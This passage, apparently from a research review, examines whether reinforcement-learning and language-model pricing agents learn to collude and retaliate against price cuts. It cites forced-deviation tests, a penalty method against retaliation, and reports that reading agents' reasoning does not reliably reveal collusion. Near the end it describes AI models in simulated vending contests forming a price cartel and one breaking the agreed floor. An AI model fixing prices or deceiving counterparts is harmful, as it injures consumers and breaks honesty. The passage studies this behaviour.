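In 2020, Calvano and colleagues paired trained agents with unfamiliar partners, with exploration off but learning on. The profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, so they called coordination "almost completely pair-specific". The agents then adapted and settled down again in less than a tenth of their original training time, at a somewhat lower profit gain than with their original partners.

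Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, also switched learning off. They used a version of the market with 20 prices and production costs between 1 and 1.7. During training, the average profit gain was between 70 and 87 percent, depending on costs. When they paired agents from separate training runs, profits fell to about the Nash level, and more rounds of play didn't raise them. A new partner with different costs reduced the profit gain by 72 percent on average. When they let the agents learn again, still without exploration, much of the collusion came back, but slowly.

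Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze agents that chose among 15 prices, then rematched them at random. Across 2,000 random matchings, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. If both firms charged the average price, the profit gain would be about 0.87 before rematching and 0.22 after, close to the 2020 figures.

The index was still only 0.138 when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched agents from pairs that had settled on the same price, so differences in the agents' usual prices can't be the whole explanation. Such differences could matter because when an agent used to 1.78 meets one used to 1.85, each treats the other's usual price as a departure. These figures are averages over all 225 starting states. Two agents both used to 1.78 would stay there if they started there, but from most other states they no longer return to it.

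Eschenbaum and colleagues show why with two pairs of agents that had settled on the same high price. One pair returned to that price from every state, while the other had several resting points. They then formed new pairs with one agent from each original pair. The agents had overfitted to their original partners, so the new pairs had several resting points, none of which was the high price all four agents had learned.

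People are unfamiliar partners too. When Werner had people play against trained algorithms, the results varied greatly, because the people used many different strategies.

The weakest step in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's argument is the conclusion they draw from the collapse. They argue that what training produced belongs only to the pair, so it is not deterrence, which is a property of an agent.

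In Abreu's theory, a punishment scheme is a joint plan for all the firms, and a threat only has to deter the firm that faces it. In the two-price market, the win-stay, lose-shift rule can take only one form, so two agents that learned it in separate runs would cooperate at once. With 15 prices, a price war and recovery can be arranged in many ways, and each pair learns its own. The collapse with unfamiliar partners is good evidence against a general policy of punishing undercutters, but a pair could still have a scheme that works between the two of them.

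When Eschenbaum and colleagues let each agent see only its own last price, as Courthoud had done, the agents in some of their markets kept prices high even with unfamiliar partners. These agents had to rely on simpler patterns that were less specific to one partner. They also couldn't retaliate, because they never saw the other agent's price.

### A cut that loses money and a plan that makes it

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirm that a forced one-round undercut usually loses money, as it did in 946 of their 1,024 pairs (92 percent). On average, the undercutting agent gained 0.035 in the round of the cut and lost 0.208 in discounted profit afterwards.

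The next test was to find the most an agent could earn, with its partner's table frozen, if it could choose its price in every later round as well. A computer can solve this exactly because the partner's response to every state is known. The best plan earned 17.5 percent more than the agent's own strategy on average, and 93.7 percent more in the most extreme case. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

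The one-shot deviation principle, a standard result in game theory, explains how both findings can be true. Against a fixed rival, a strategy is a best response from every state if the agent can't raise its profit in any state by changing one price and then returning to the strategy. If some longer plan did raise profit, a plan with a finite number of changes would too, because discounting makes distant profits almost worthless. By assumption, the last change in that plan doesn't raise profit on its own, so the agent can drop it and lose nothing. The same then applies to each earlier change in turn, so the plan can't have earned more than the original strategy.

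The principle requires checking all 225 states, whereas the forced-deviation test starts only from the prices that a pair normally charges. In the self-punishment example, the agent makes its mistake in a state that it reaches only after a cut. Once it has cut to 1.5, following its rule is worth 8.65, while going straight back to 1.9 is worth 9.00. A single cut followed by the usual rule therefore loses money, even though undercutting in every round would earn 11 percent more.

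The average gain of 17.5 percent suggests that the best plans do more than undercut. An agent that collected the extra 0.035 in every round, with no response from its partner, would gain a total of 0.035 / 0.05 = 0.70, or about 11 percent of the roughly 6.4 that a typical agent earns. Agents with low profits to begin with may account for some of the difference. In many pairs, an agent probably does best by steering its partner into states where the partner's table happens to prescribe an unusually high price, and undercutting it there.

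An agent can find a better strategy through retraining, without an exact calculation. Courthoud froze one agent of a trained pair and retrained the other, starting again from full exploration. The retrained agent earned more than before, whether each agent saw only its own price or both prices. When the frozen rival always charged the Nash price, retraining found no better strategy.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high "because deviation is never tried, not because it would not pay". They suggest calling the outcome a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's beliefs match everything it experiences but may be wrong about actions it never takes. This fits the long, profitable plans, which the agents almost certainly never tried. It fits single price cuts less well, because agents do try those at random during training. The low value they learn for these cuts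 is usually correct, since the partner's response makes them unprofitable. Late in training, single cuts are also nearly the only deviations a Q-learner tries. Retaliation can therefore keep such an agent from undercutting, but it offers little protection against a competitor that plans ahead.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that the tables are unreliable away from the usual prices because the agents visit fewer and fewer states as exploration fades, and the entries for the other states stop changing. They reasoned that a finer price grid should make this worse, and the collusion index did fall, from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200.

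The results on fine grids may instead reflect too little training. With 200 prices, a table has eight million entries, and two million rounds of training can't reach most of them. An index of 0.23 corresponds to a price of about 1.58, which is also the best price against a rival that chooses at random. If the tables started out as they did in 2020, these agents may have kept the price they preferred before training. Calvano and colleagues, who trained their agents until they settled, still found a profit gain of 70 percent with 100 prices.

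### Were half of the original pairs in equilibrium?

The 17.5 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the 2020 article. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions both agents played a best response to each other at their usual prices. The average loss from not doing so was 0.2 percent. They concluded that there was very little scope for exploiting the trained agents, "no matter how smart the opponent is".

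Different training explains at most part of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs without restarts and stopped them by the 2020 rule. A one-round price cut lost money in all five, but the best plan still gained 10.4 percent on average. Five pairs is a small sample, but 10.4 percent is about fifty times the 2020 figure.

They think the 2020 check tested only whether an agent could gain by changing one price and then returning to its own strategy. If so, the numbers are compatible. The 2020 loss was 0.2 percent at the usual prices but averaged 1.8 percent across all states. The gain from a long plan is the discounted sum of the gains from its single steps, so at a discount factor of 0.95, a steady gain per round adds up to 20 times as much. A plan that gained 0.5 percent per round would gain about 10 percent in total, and one that gained 0.9 percent per round would gain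 about 18 percent.

The 2020 text, however, mostly suggests a full best-response check. The online appendix defines the loss as the gap between what an agent earned and the most it could have earned with a best response to its rival's final strategy, which is the same quantity that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated. The article leaves some doubt because it says that fixing the rival's strategy produces a system of linear equations for the true Q-values. Each Q-value depends on the agent's best price in the next state, so the equations are linear only if the agent's own later prices are fixed too. Calvano and colleagues may have solved such a system repeatedly, improving the strategy each time, which is a standard way to find a full best response. Or they may have solved it once with the agent's own strategy held fixed, which would be the narrower check.

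If they did calculate a full best response, as the appendix says, the gap between 0.2 percent and 10.4 percent remains unexplained. Running the 2026 calculation on agents trained with the original code would settle the question. Calvano and colleagues have deposited their replication files, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have published their scripts and tables.

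## Neural-network agents, and agents trained not to retaliate

A neural network replaces the separate entries of a Q-table with one formula, so what it learns about one price also changes its estimates for similar prices. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) put neural-network agents into the 2020 market. Frick mainly wanted to know whether better learners reach high prices much sooner than Q-learners, but he also ran the forced-deviation test.

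### How a soft actor-critic agent learns

Frick's agents use an algorithm called soft actor-critic, which has two parts. The critic takes last round's prices and a possible next price, and estimates how much profit above the agent's long-run average that price will bring, without discounting later profit. The actor takes last round's prices and outputs an average price and a spread, and the agent draws its next price from that distribution. Training adjusts the critic's estimates to fit the profits the agent earns, and shifts the actor towards prices that the critic estimates to be more profitable.

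A soft actor-critic agent can charge any price in the permitted range, not just one of 15. A Q-learner estimates the value of each price separately, so doing badly at 1.50 doesn't change its estimate for 1.54, whereas a soft actor-critic agent that does badly at 1.50 also lowers its estimate for nearby prices such as 1.51. It learns from each round many times, because it stores past rounds and trains on a random batch of 128 of them at every step. It also learns how much to experiment in each situation, subject to an overall target for randomness.

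This way of learning affects how we should interpret retaliation. The actor sets prices in situations it has never encountered by extending what it learned in similar ones, so an agent may answer an unusual price cut with a low price it has never tried there. The store holds 100,000 rounds, so after 50,000 rounds it still contains all of training, including rounds in which the rival priced quite differently. Frick found that agents that had learned to punish tended to keep doing so until identical rounds filled the store, so their retaliation may depend on keeping old examples of disturbances.

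### What 100 pairs learned

Frick trained 100 pairs for 50,000 rounds each. At one price per hour, this would take almost six years, compared with nearly a century for the 850,000 rounds of the 2020 experiment. Prices first fell towards the Nash price and then rose. The final profit gain ranged from 10 to 60 percent and averaged about 30 percent, equivalent to both firms charging about 1.56. Frick calculated that firms pricing at random would have reached 40 percent, more than the average pair did.

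He then froze the agents, removed their random variation and ran the forced-deviation test on each. The test used the most profitable one-round cut and measured profit over 100 rounds. In 36 percent of these tests, the cut brought no gain.

Frick's summary makes the stronger claim that high prices are mutual best responses in 36 percent of simulations. Both agents' cuts must fail for a pair to qualify, so the share of pairs could be lower than 36 percent. A failed cut also doesn't prove that the agent is playing a best response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found tabular agents that lost money from single cuts but could have earned much more with a longer plan. Frick did repeat the same cut for five rounds, and 83 percent of the cuts that had failed once still failed.

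The share of failed cuts was already 41 percent after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the Nash price. It fell to 29 percent at 30,000 rounds, then rose to 36 percent. Near the Nash price, undercutting gains so little that even a slight reaction can make it unprofitable.

Most of the profitable cuts gained only hundredths of a percent or less. These figures are small largely because Frick averaged the gain over 100 rounds, so an extra 1 percent in a single round becomes 0.01 percent. They therefore don't show that retaliation almost cancelled the gain. The table uses the demand formula to show what one undercut would earn if the rival never reacted, across the range of profit gains that Frick found.

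| Profit gain | Both firms' price | Extra profit in the round of the cut | Averaged over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.50 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 1.56 | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 60% | 1.66 | 3.9% | 0.039% |

In Frick's tests, the median gain was 0.003 percent, and a quarter of the cuts gained 0.017 percent or more. Agents at such prices would earn about this much from a cut that drew no response. Nearly a third of the unprofitable cuts lost less than 0.2 percent of one round's profit, whereas the average loss in the 2020 experiment was 60 to 80 percent.

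### Price wars in the pairs that passed

Where the price cut failed, Frick found that the rival lowered its price in the next round and both prices then climbed gradually back. The agents had learned to match each other's prices, and after a round of equal low prices both charged slightly more. If only one raised its price, the recovery stalled. Responses varied less between pairs of these agents than between pairs of Q-learners, as one would expect from agents that generalise across similar prices.

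Frick's graphs of these price wars include only cases in which the forced cut was unprofitable. The forced cut is the one that earns the most in its own round, so it can be unprofitable overall only if profits fall afterwards, which usually requires a period of low prices. Selecting these cases therefore almost guarantees that the graphs will show a price war, and this largely explains why Frick finds the pattern in every pair he kept. The graphs show what effective retaliation looks like, but not how often agents learn it.

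Frick acknowledges that generalizing from the restricted set to all the runs would overstate how reliably the agents learn to collude. He also says that about 20 percent of the simulations in which a price cut was profitable showed a similar but weaker price war. Adding these to the cases that passed suggests that about half of the agents retaliated in some form. With three firms, the average profit gain fell to about 25 percent and the share that passed fell to 30 percent.

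For other deviations, Frick examines one pair of agents and traces where its prices go from many starting points. This pair has two resting points, one near the Nash price and the other slightly above the monopoly price. The agents return to the higher point after a small deviation, but after a large one they move to the lower point and stay there. Frick says that the other pairs look similar and have one or two resting points. So although the agents forgive on average, some pairs respond to a single large price cut much as grim trigger would.

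Frick also discusses an upward deviation, to the monopoly price. He thinks a collusive strategy should punish this too, because it disrupts the agreed prices even though it benefits the rival. Epivent and Lambin, by contrast, treat price wars after price rises as evidence against deterrence. Frick describes the agents as charging low prices when the rival's price is low and high prices when it is high, which suggests they respond less aggressively to price rises than Epivent and Lambin's agents do. But he does not report the average response to a forced rise, so it remains unclear whether neural-network agents also start price wars when a rival raises its price, as the tabular agents do.

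### High profits from agents that do not react

Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that learns only from rounds played under its current pricing rule and then discards them. These agents reached profit gains above 80 percent in about 5,000 rounds, which was far higher than soft actor-critic agents achieved and ten times faster. But they charged high prices whatever the rival did. Frick expected this because algorithms of this type tend to generalise poorly. Once both agents price high, their recent experience contains few deep price cuts, so they have little chance to learn a response.

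The agents that punished were therefore not the most profitable in Frick's study. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) found supracompetitive prices with the same algorithm and with deep Q-networks, even when the agents had limited information about their competitors' prices. A deep Q-network replaces the Q-table with a neural network but still chooses from a fixed list of prices. According to Frick, Hettich showed in 2021 that these networks can settle on high prices faster than tabular agents in the 2020 market.

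Tinoco, Abeliuk and Ruiz del Solar (2025), in *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran a forced-deviation test on deep Q-networks in a market where costs sometimes rise. The agents' profit gain was about 30 percent. After 350,000 rounds, the researchers forced one agent down to the Nash price and watched a second agent for five rounds. The second agent lowered its price in only 2 of 50 experiments.

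Some mild reactions may have been too small to appear, because the agents chose among 15 markups from −50 to 200 percent of cost, about 18 percentage points apart. A cut as large as the one tabular agents made in 2020, about 0.24 at a cost of 1, should still have been visible. When Tinoco and colleagues froze randomly chosen agents and put them in a new market, profits did not fall, whereas tabular agents lost most of their extra profit with new partners. The steady profits are also consistent with agents that charge high prices without relying on a particular partner's responses.

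### Retaliation in a trading game

Whether agents learn to retaliate depends on more than the choice of algorithm. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) also uses proximal policy optimisation, but in a trading game. Two agents must each sell 100 units of an asset in ten steps, and every sale lowers the price for both. They do best together if both spread their sales evenly, but either can gain by selling sooner. The agents remember prices and their own trades within a game, but nothing from earlier games.

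All ten pairs of agents did better than in the Nash equilibrium. The researchers then forced one agent to sell more at the start, and the other sold faster over the next few steps. To measure the effect of this response, they repeated the deviation with the other agent held to its usual schedule. Unlike the ordinary test, this separates losses caused by the rival from losses the forced agent causes itself. In every pair, whichever agent deviated lost more from the response than it had gained by deviating. The result held in all 10,000 test games, but random price changes were negligible, so these amount to about 20 separate cases.

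The retaliating agent earned about as much as it would have by keeping to its schedule, and it could have earned more with selling plans that hurt its opponent less. Koulouris and Campajola take this as evidence that the retaliation was punishment, but an agent that had learned only roughly how to respond to a rare event would also miss better plans. They also found that similar deviations became more common during training and then rarer, which they attribute to deterrence. Exploration was falling over the same period, so accidental deviations would have become rarer anyway.

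These agents differed from Frick's in their memory, their training and the game they played, and the experiments do not show which difference mattered.

### A penalty for answering low prices with low prices

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, tried to stop agents from learning to retaliate. Their method, CURB, reduces an agent's reward when the agent prices differently after low prices from its rival than after high ones.

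CURB looks at the last 500 rounds and counts a rival's price as low if it is below the rival's median. It then compares how often the agent chose each price after low and after high rival prices. Suppose that after high prices the agent charged 1.78 in 90 percent of rounds and 1.54 in the rest, while after low prices it charged 1.78 in 30 percent and 1.54 in 70 percent. The measure of difference, called total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute gaps:

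½ × (|0.9 − 0.3| + |0.1 − 0.7|) = 0.6

This measure is 0 if the agent prices the same way in both cases and 1 if the two sets of prices never overlap. CURB multiplies it by a penalty strength and subtracts the result from the reward, on a scale where monopoly profit is 1. With a strength of 0.2, this agent, whose measure is 0.6, would lose 0.12 in each round. The penalty applies only if the agent's average price is lower after the rival's low prices.

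Sivachandran and Paleja recognised that agents could avoid the penalty by always charging the monopoly price, so they added invented experiences. Every 100 rounds, each agent receives five examples in which it undercuts and its rival keeps cooperating. Each agent receives 150,000 of these examples over 3 million rounds, compared with about 250,000 prices it tries at random.

For each setting, they trained 20 pairs of Q-learners in the 2020 market. Without the intervention, average prices were about 1.82 and the profit gain was 88 percent. With a penalty strength of 0.2 and the invented experiences, prices fell to about 1.47, the Nash price, and the profit gain fell to 0.3 percent. A strength of 0.05 had little effect. With three firms, it took a strength of 0.5 to bring profits close to the competitive level, and the same strength did so for two firms that chose quantities. The method also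 substantially reduced the profits of deep Q-networks that set prices.

### Why prices fell

The researchers tested each half of CURB separately. The penalty alone only partly lowered profits, and the invented experiences alone had almost no effect. This fits the view that retaliation had been deterring undercutting. While rivals still retaliate, an agent's real experiences contradict the invented ones. Once rivals stop, the agent still has to discover that undercutting is profitable, and the invented experiences help it do so faster.

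In a test of agents trained with the penalty alone, at a strength of 0.5, one agent was forced to cut its price and its rival kept its own price unchanged. So the penalty can remove retaliation. But profits fell only partway, which suggests that retaliation was not all that kept prices up, or that agents can replace it by charging high prices whatever their rivals do.

Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, give another reason to expect this. They compared agents that always faced the same partner with agents that changed partners. The agents had a small language model attached, but a Q-table set their prices. Keeping the same partner raised prices even when the agents could not see their partner's prices and so could not retaliate.

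CURB also penalises ordinary adjustment to a rival's lower price, not just punishment. Arslan and colleagues found that, where rivals' prices were visible, this adjustment accounted for a third to a half of the apparent punishment in cases where the rival could detect the cut. After they subtracted it, their planned test for learned punishment was inconclusive, but the test had only about an even chance of detecting the effect they were looking for.

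The penalty may also lower prices by disturbing learning. It continues to apply while earlier retaliation remains in the 500-round record, even in rounds when both firms charge high prices. This lowers the table entries for an agent's usual prices, while entries it rarely updates stay as they were. The agent may then leave a high price because other prices now have higher entries, rather than because undercutting has become safe.

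Sivachandran and Paleja give a proof that, with a strong enough penalty, no punishment scheme can be a stable outcome of learning. The proof has a weak step, because it treats the penalty as equal for every price, so the penalty cannot change which price has the highest entry in the agent's table. It then assumes that the agent will switch to a penalty-free strategy because that strategy is worth more overall, but a Q-learner compares the entries for individual prices, not the values of whole strategies. A calculation from the demand formula also shows that the theorem requires a penalty strength of at least about 1 in this market, whereas strengths of 0.2 and 0.5 were enough to lower prices in the simulations. Something other than the mechanism in the proof may therefore have lowered them.

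Lower prices after an intervention do not show what had kept prices high. As a comparison, Sivachandran and Paleja also trained agents on a platform that uses sellers' current prices to decide which sellers customers see. The platform's rule did not target retaliation, but when they moved these agents to the ordinary market, the profit gain was only 7 percent.

A better control would give agents penalties of the same size and timing as those another pair received, so that the penalties were unrelated to the agents' own retaliation. If prices fell just as far, disrupted learning would be the more likely explanation. If prices stayed high, the case that retaliation had been supporting them would be much stronger.

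## Language-model pricing agents that give price wars as a reason

The agents discussed so far gave researchers only prices, profits and table entries to interpret. Agents built on large language models can also write an explanation and a plan before they set a price. Researchers can read the plan and replace it to see whether the price changes. They can also check whether agents that write about price wars actually start them.

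### Two instructions, two price levels

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two such agents into the 2020 market to set prices for 300 rounds. Neither agent knows the demand formula or that its competitor is a program, and they can communicate only through prices. Each round, an agent receives its unit cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and both firms' prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 rounds. It also receives the plans file and the insights file that it wrote the round before. It then writes its observations, new versions of both files and finally a price.

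The researchers first tested five models as monopolists. Only GPT-4 found the best price in all three runs, so they used it for the main experiment. They told every agent that its top priority was long-run profit, and added one of two instructions, P1 or P2. In P1, they warned the agent against actions that undermine profitability. In P2, they invited it to try risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. Neither instruction mentions collusion or retaliation.

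In 21 runs with each instruction, prices ended above the Nash level. P2 agents charged 1.69 on average over the last 50 rounds, with a profit gain of about 0.55. P1 agents charged more, sometimes more than the monopoly price, and their joint profit came close to the monopoly level. When Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment in February 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79 and the profit gain about 0.43.

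### Plans that mention price wars

The GPT-4 agents rarely wrote about price wars. Fish and colleagues split all the plans into 88,419 sentences and found the phrase "price war" or "pricing war" in 239 of them. Two agents wrote plans over 300 rounds in each of the 42 runs, so fewer than one plan in a hundred contained either phrase. A program that measures similarity between texts rated 221 of these sentences closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. P1 agents wrote about 60 percent of them.

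Fish and colleagues also measured how an agent's price varied with both firms' prices in the previous round. When the rival had charged 0.10 less, a P1 agent charged about 0.010 less and a P2 agent about 0.002 less. Agents also tended to stay near their own last price, so these small changes took several rounds to fade. The researchers say the pattern is consistent with a reward-punishment scheme that is steeper under P1.

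The pattern is weak evidence of punishment. An agent that cared only about the current round would lower its price by about 0.04, four times as much as the P1 agents did. Tran and Yu show that the measure can mislead. They ran the same set-up with gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, and told some agents that only the current round's profit counted. Those agents had no reason to punish anyone, and they set the lowest prices of any gpt-oss-20b group. Their prices still followed the rival's last price twice as closely as GPT-4's had.

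### Replacing the plan

Fish and colleagues tested whether the agents' written concerns about price wars affect prices, using three sentences from P1 plans. One includes the advice to "avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war". They went back to rounds 2 to 13 of every run, replaced one agent's plan with one of these sentences, erased its insights and had it set a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original run. The effect was larger for P2 agents (0.058) than for P1 agents (0.020). The researchers take this as a sign that P1 agents were already inclined to avoid price wars.

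Erasing the insights might have changed the price by itself. In a separate test with a single seller, agents found the monopoly price in 6 of 12 runs when they lost both files every round, and in 12 of 12 when they kept them. But Fish and colleagues also erased the same files in trials with four sentences that recommend undercutting, and prices in those trials fell by 0.038. The gap of 0.077 between the two sets of trials must come from the sentences, since everything else was the same. The gap is similar under both instructions, at 0.070 for P1 and 0.083 for P2.

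So the plans do affect the price that the model sets. It is less clear that the concern about a price war causes the effect. Each implanted sentence contains advice (don't drop the price sharply, don't keep undercutting) as well as a reason for it, and a model trained to follow instructions might act on the advice and ignore the reason. Implanting the same advice with a different reason, or with none, would test whether the reason matters. The trials also cover only the first 13 rounds, whereas the high prices that need explaining come from the last 50.

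Another of their experiments counts against a simple link between mentions of price wars and price levels. Fish and colleagues changed P2 to state that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit. Plans were then 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars, but the average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. They speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model attend to it more, which may have offset the effect of the instruction.

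### Forcing a language model's rival to cut

None of this shows what an agent does when its rival undercuts it. Tran and Yu tested that by forcing a 10 percent price cut in one of their paired copies of a market. The responses below are divided by the size of the forced cut, so 1 means the other agent matched it in full. The last column shows how far an agent that maximises only current profit would follow the cut.

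| Agent | Responses that mention a price war or retaliation | Response to the forced cut | One-round best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 1.01 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2, told that only the current round counts | 2% | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5% | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5% | 0.23 | 0.41 |

GPT-5.2 is the only model in the table whose response clearly exceeded the benchmark, and it also wrote about price wars far more often than the others. Many of its plans contain an explicit rule, such as matching a competitor's cut in the next round but not going below it.

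Across a wider set of agents, though, what an agent writes about price wars is a poor guide to how it sets prices. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, mentioned price wars or retaliation in about 15 percent of its responses when it reasoned before answering, but when a rival cut its price, it lowered its own no further than a one-round best response would. Tran and Yu also instructed the same model, without reasoning first, to hold the monopoly price and punish any undercut with one round at the Nash price. It did so every time, yet its responses almost never mentioned either term.

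High prices don't require a strategy about rivals either. Phi-4, another open model, set prices 85 percent of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. But when Tran and Yu multiplied all costs and prices by ten, which shouldn't change a firm's strategy, Phi-4 priced at about the Nash level. It seems to have been choosing familiar-looking numbers.

### The same plan with a different goal

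GPT-5.2's eight runs ended at very different prices, and only two settled at cartel-like levels, 75 and 88 percent of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. In one of those two, both firms charged about 1.81, and one firm wrote in its plan that it aimed to preserve that price. When Tran and Yu forced one firm to cut its price to 1.63, the other matched it a round later, and in five of six trials both firms were back at the old price the round after that.

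The demand formula shows why matching deters the cut. The forced agent gains 0.039 in the round of the cut. If it then returns to 1.81 while its rival is at 1.63, it earns 0.230 instead of 0.328, so it loses overall. The rival, however, profits from matching. Once the forced agent is back at 1.81, the rival earns 0.367 by charging 1.63, compared with 0.328 by staying at 1.81. The rival could have made that gain in any earlier round by undercutting first, so its decision to wait until the other firm cut its price still needs explaining.

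Tran and Yu then rebuilt this run with the same price history and the same plan and insights files, changing only the goal, which now told the agents that future profit did not count. In four trials, the response to the cut fell from full matching to an average of 0.40, close to a one-round best response, even though the agent's prompt still included the rule about matching cuts. They conclude that the model follows the plan only when future profit counts.

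This is the most informative of the language-model experiments because it keeps the agent's written reason fixed and changes the goal that reason is supposed to serve. If the agent were simply following its written plan, changing the goal should have made no difference. However, the result comes from a single run, which the researchers picked because its prices were high.

It also leaves open which part of the behaviour the new goal removed. An agent that maximises current profit would charge about 1.62 against a rival at 1.81, and about 1.54 against one at 1.63. That drop is 0.43 times the rival's cut, close to the measured response. The short-sighted agent may therefore have given up the high price in both copies of the market, and charged less after the cut than the agent that "retaliated". If so, concern for later profit explains why GPT-5.2 kept its price high until someone undercut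 it, but the result doesn't show that GPT-5.2 matched the cut to teach the other firm anything.

### Comparing stated reasons with prices across models

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, asked whether someone could detect collusion by reading the agents' reasoning. They ran nine models in the same market with two firms, and eight of those models with three, for 300 rounds per run. From each agent's text they extracted the causes and effects it described, such as its competitor's price affecting its own sales. From the price records they estimated which variables helped predict which others. They scored the overlap between the described and estimated relationships from 0 to 1.

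With two firms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest profit gain, 0.98, and one of the lower overlap scores, 0.68. GPT-5 had the highest overlap score, 0.94, and a profit gain of 0.56. Across all nine models, profit gain and overlap had no significant relationship. Lee and Park conclude that reading an agent's reasoning can't be the only safeguard against collusion.

Lee and Park's method can't test the price-war explanation. They recorded when an agent mentioned the risk of a price war, but the price data doesn't measure that risk, so they had to drop it from the comparison. Their statistics also depend on price changes. If two agents held a steady high price because each expected retaliation, the method would detect almost nothing, and the agents' accurate accounts of the threat would seem to describe something that wasn't happening. Like Tran and Yu, Lee and Park suggest testing how agents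 respond to competitor moves that did not occur in normal play.

### Sellers that can write to each other

In simulated businesses where the agents can communicate, some propose price-fixing outright. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has models run competing vending machines. In one contest, according to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote "My pricing coordination worked!" after organising a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3.

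In a later contest, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed for a simulated year. They could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). In a TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost the models $1.50. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

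These episodes are clearer evidence of purpose than any price series, because Sol told its competitors what the price floor was for. But they are about making and breaking agreements. To measure retaliation, Andon Labs would need to rerun the same market with Sol keeping its agreements, then compare the other sellers' prices in the two runs.

### What the models have read

Language models learn from text that includes economics papers, business advice and antitrust cases. Fish and colleagues think it plausible that such documents influence the agents' prices, but note that nobody can yet reliably trace a model's output to particular documents. An agent that mentions the risk of a price war in its plan may therefore be repeating common business advice about cutting prices, regardless of what it has seen in its own market.

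Models are not likely to start a price war just because they have read about them. Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against a scripted rival that undercut the monopoly price in about half of all rounds. A harsh price war would have stopped the undercutting for ten rounds, and early in a session it would have earned more than matching the rival's price. In each of nine training runs, the model tried such a war between 5 and 23 times in roughly 40,000 replies and never learned to use it. Models without this training, with up to 32 billion parameters (about fifty times as many), tried it in at most 1.5 percent of their replies.

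The trained agents learned to match the rival's last price instead. This did not deter the scripted rival, which returned to the monopoly price after each cut whether or not the agent responded. But when Tran and Yu paired each agent with a copy of itself, matching made a 10 percent cut unprofitable in four of the nine cases. These agents had learned a response that could protect a high price, even though it did not deter the rival they learned it against.

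An agent that learned about price wars from its training text may still keep prices high to avoid one, just as a human manager might after reading about them in a textbook. GPT-5.2 had the same training text under both goals, but it mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses when future profit counted and in 2 percent when it did not. This difference shows that it doesn't mention price wars out of a fixed habit when writing about prices, but a rationalisation fitted to each goal would produce the same difference.

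## Whether learned retaliation is chosen for its effect on the rival

When B answers A's undercut with a low price, the low price may raise B's profit in that round, bring high prices back sooner, or teach A to stop undercutting. Raising profit in that round requires no strategy. The other two effects would make the retaliation instrumental, meaning that B acts for the sake of A's later prices. But researchers disagree about what "for the sake of" could mean when B is a table of numbers.

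### Retaliation that was kept because it paid

Calvano and colleagues describe their agents' strategies as having a finite phase of punishment. The best defence of that description draws on philosophical accounts that explain purpose through history. In *Functions* (1973), Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Hearts pump blood and make noise, but only pumping is their function, because animals have hearts as a result of pumping having kept their ancestors alive. Fred Dretske applied a similar idea to learning in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). An animal's internal state signals some condition, and it comes to cause a movement because that movement was rewarded when the condition held. The state triggers the movement each time, but the history of reward explains why it triggers that movement rather than another.

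A Q-table fits this account well. B's state "I charged 1.925 and the other firm charged 1.473" arises when A has undercut B. During training, B tries different prices in that state, and if low prices lead back to high profits sooner, the table's values for those prices rise. B then charges a low price in that state because of the profits that followed low prices during training. For two win-stay, lose-shift players, about half of the advantage of retaliating comes from later profit. On this view, B's training history is enough to give its retaliation a purpose.

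Wright's account also limits the purpose of B's price cut to effects that raised the entry. A's return to high prices raised it, but A's learning to undercut less often raised it only by making every route back to high prices more valuable. So the account supports the claim that B cuts its price to get prices back up much more strongly than the claim that B does so to deter A.

Deterrence might still be the function of retaliation if selection acts on whole pairs of agents. If B's retaliation is too weak to make undercutting unprofitable, A is likely to learn to undercut, and high prices collapse. The pairs that still charge high prices at the end of training would then tend to be the ones whose retaliation deters. But something can persist because of an effect without that effect being its function. In a counterexample Mark Bedau discussed in 1991, a stick floating down a stream gets pinned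 against a rock by the backwash it creates, but holding itself in place is not the stick's function. A firm that trained many agents and deployed the most profitable would be a better case of selection, though the researchers in these experiments don't discard the less profitable pairs.

A more practical difficulty is that B may not have tried its low price often enough in training to learn from the results. With a learning rate of 0.15, an entry's starting value still has a weight of 44 percent after five updates and about 4 percent after twenty. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that entries away from the usual prices either keep their starting values or reflect only a few samples. Where that is so, B did not learn its low price from the results of charging it. A researcher could check this by logging every update during training and tracing how each entry got its value. To explain the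 price wars that follow price rises in the same way, the agent must also have had experience of responding to rises, because its table has separate entries for each state and its experience of undercuts doesn't directly change the entries for rises.

### A table with no rival in it

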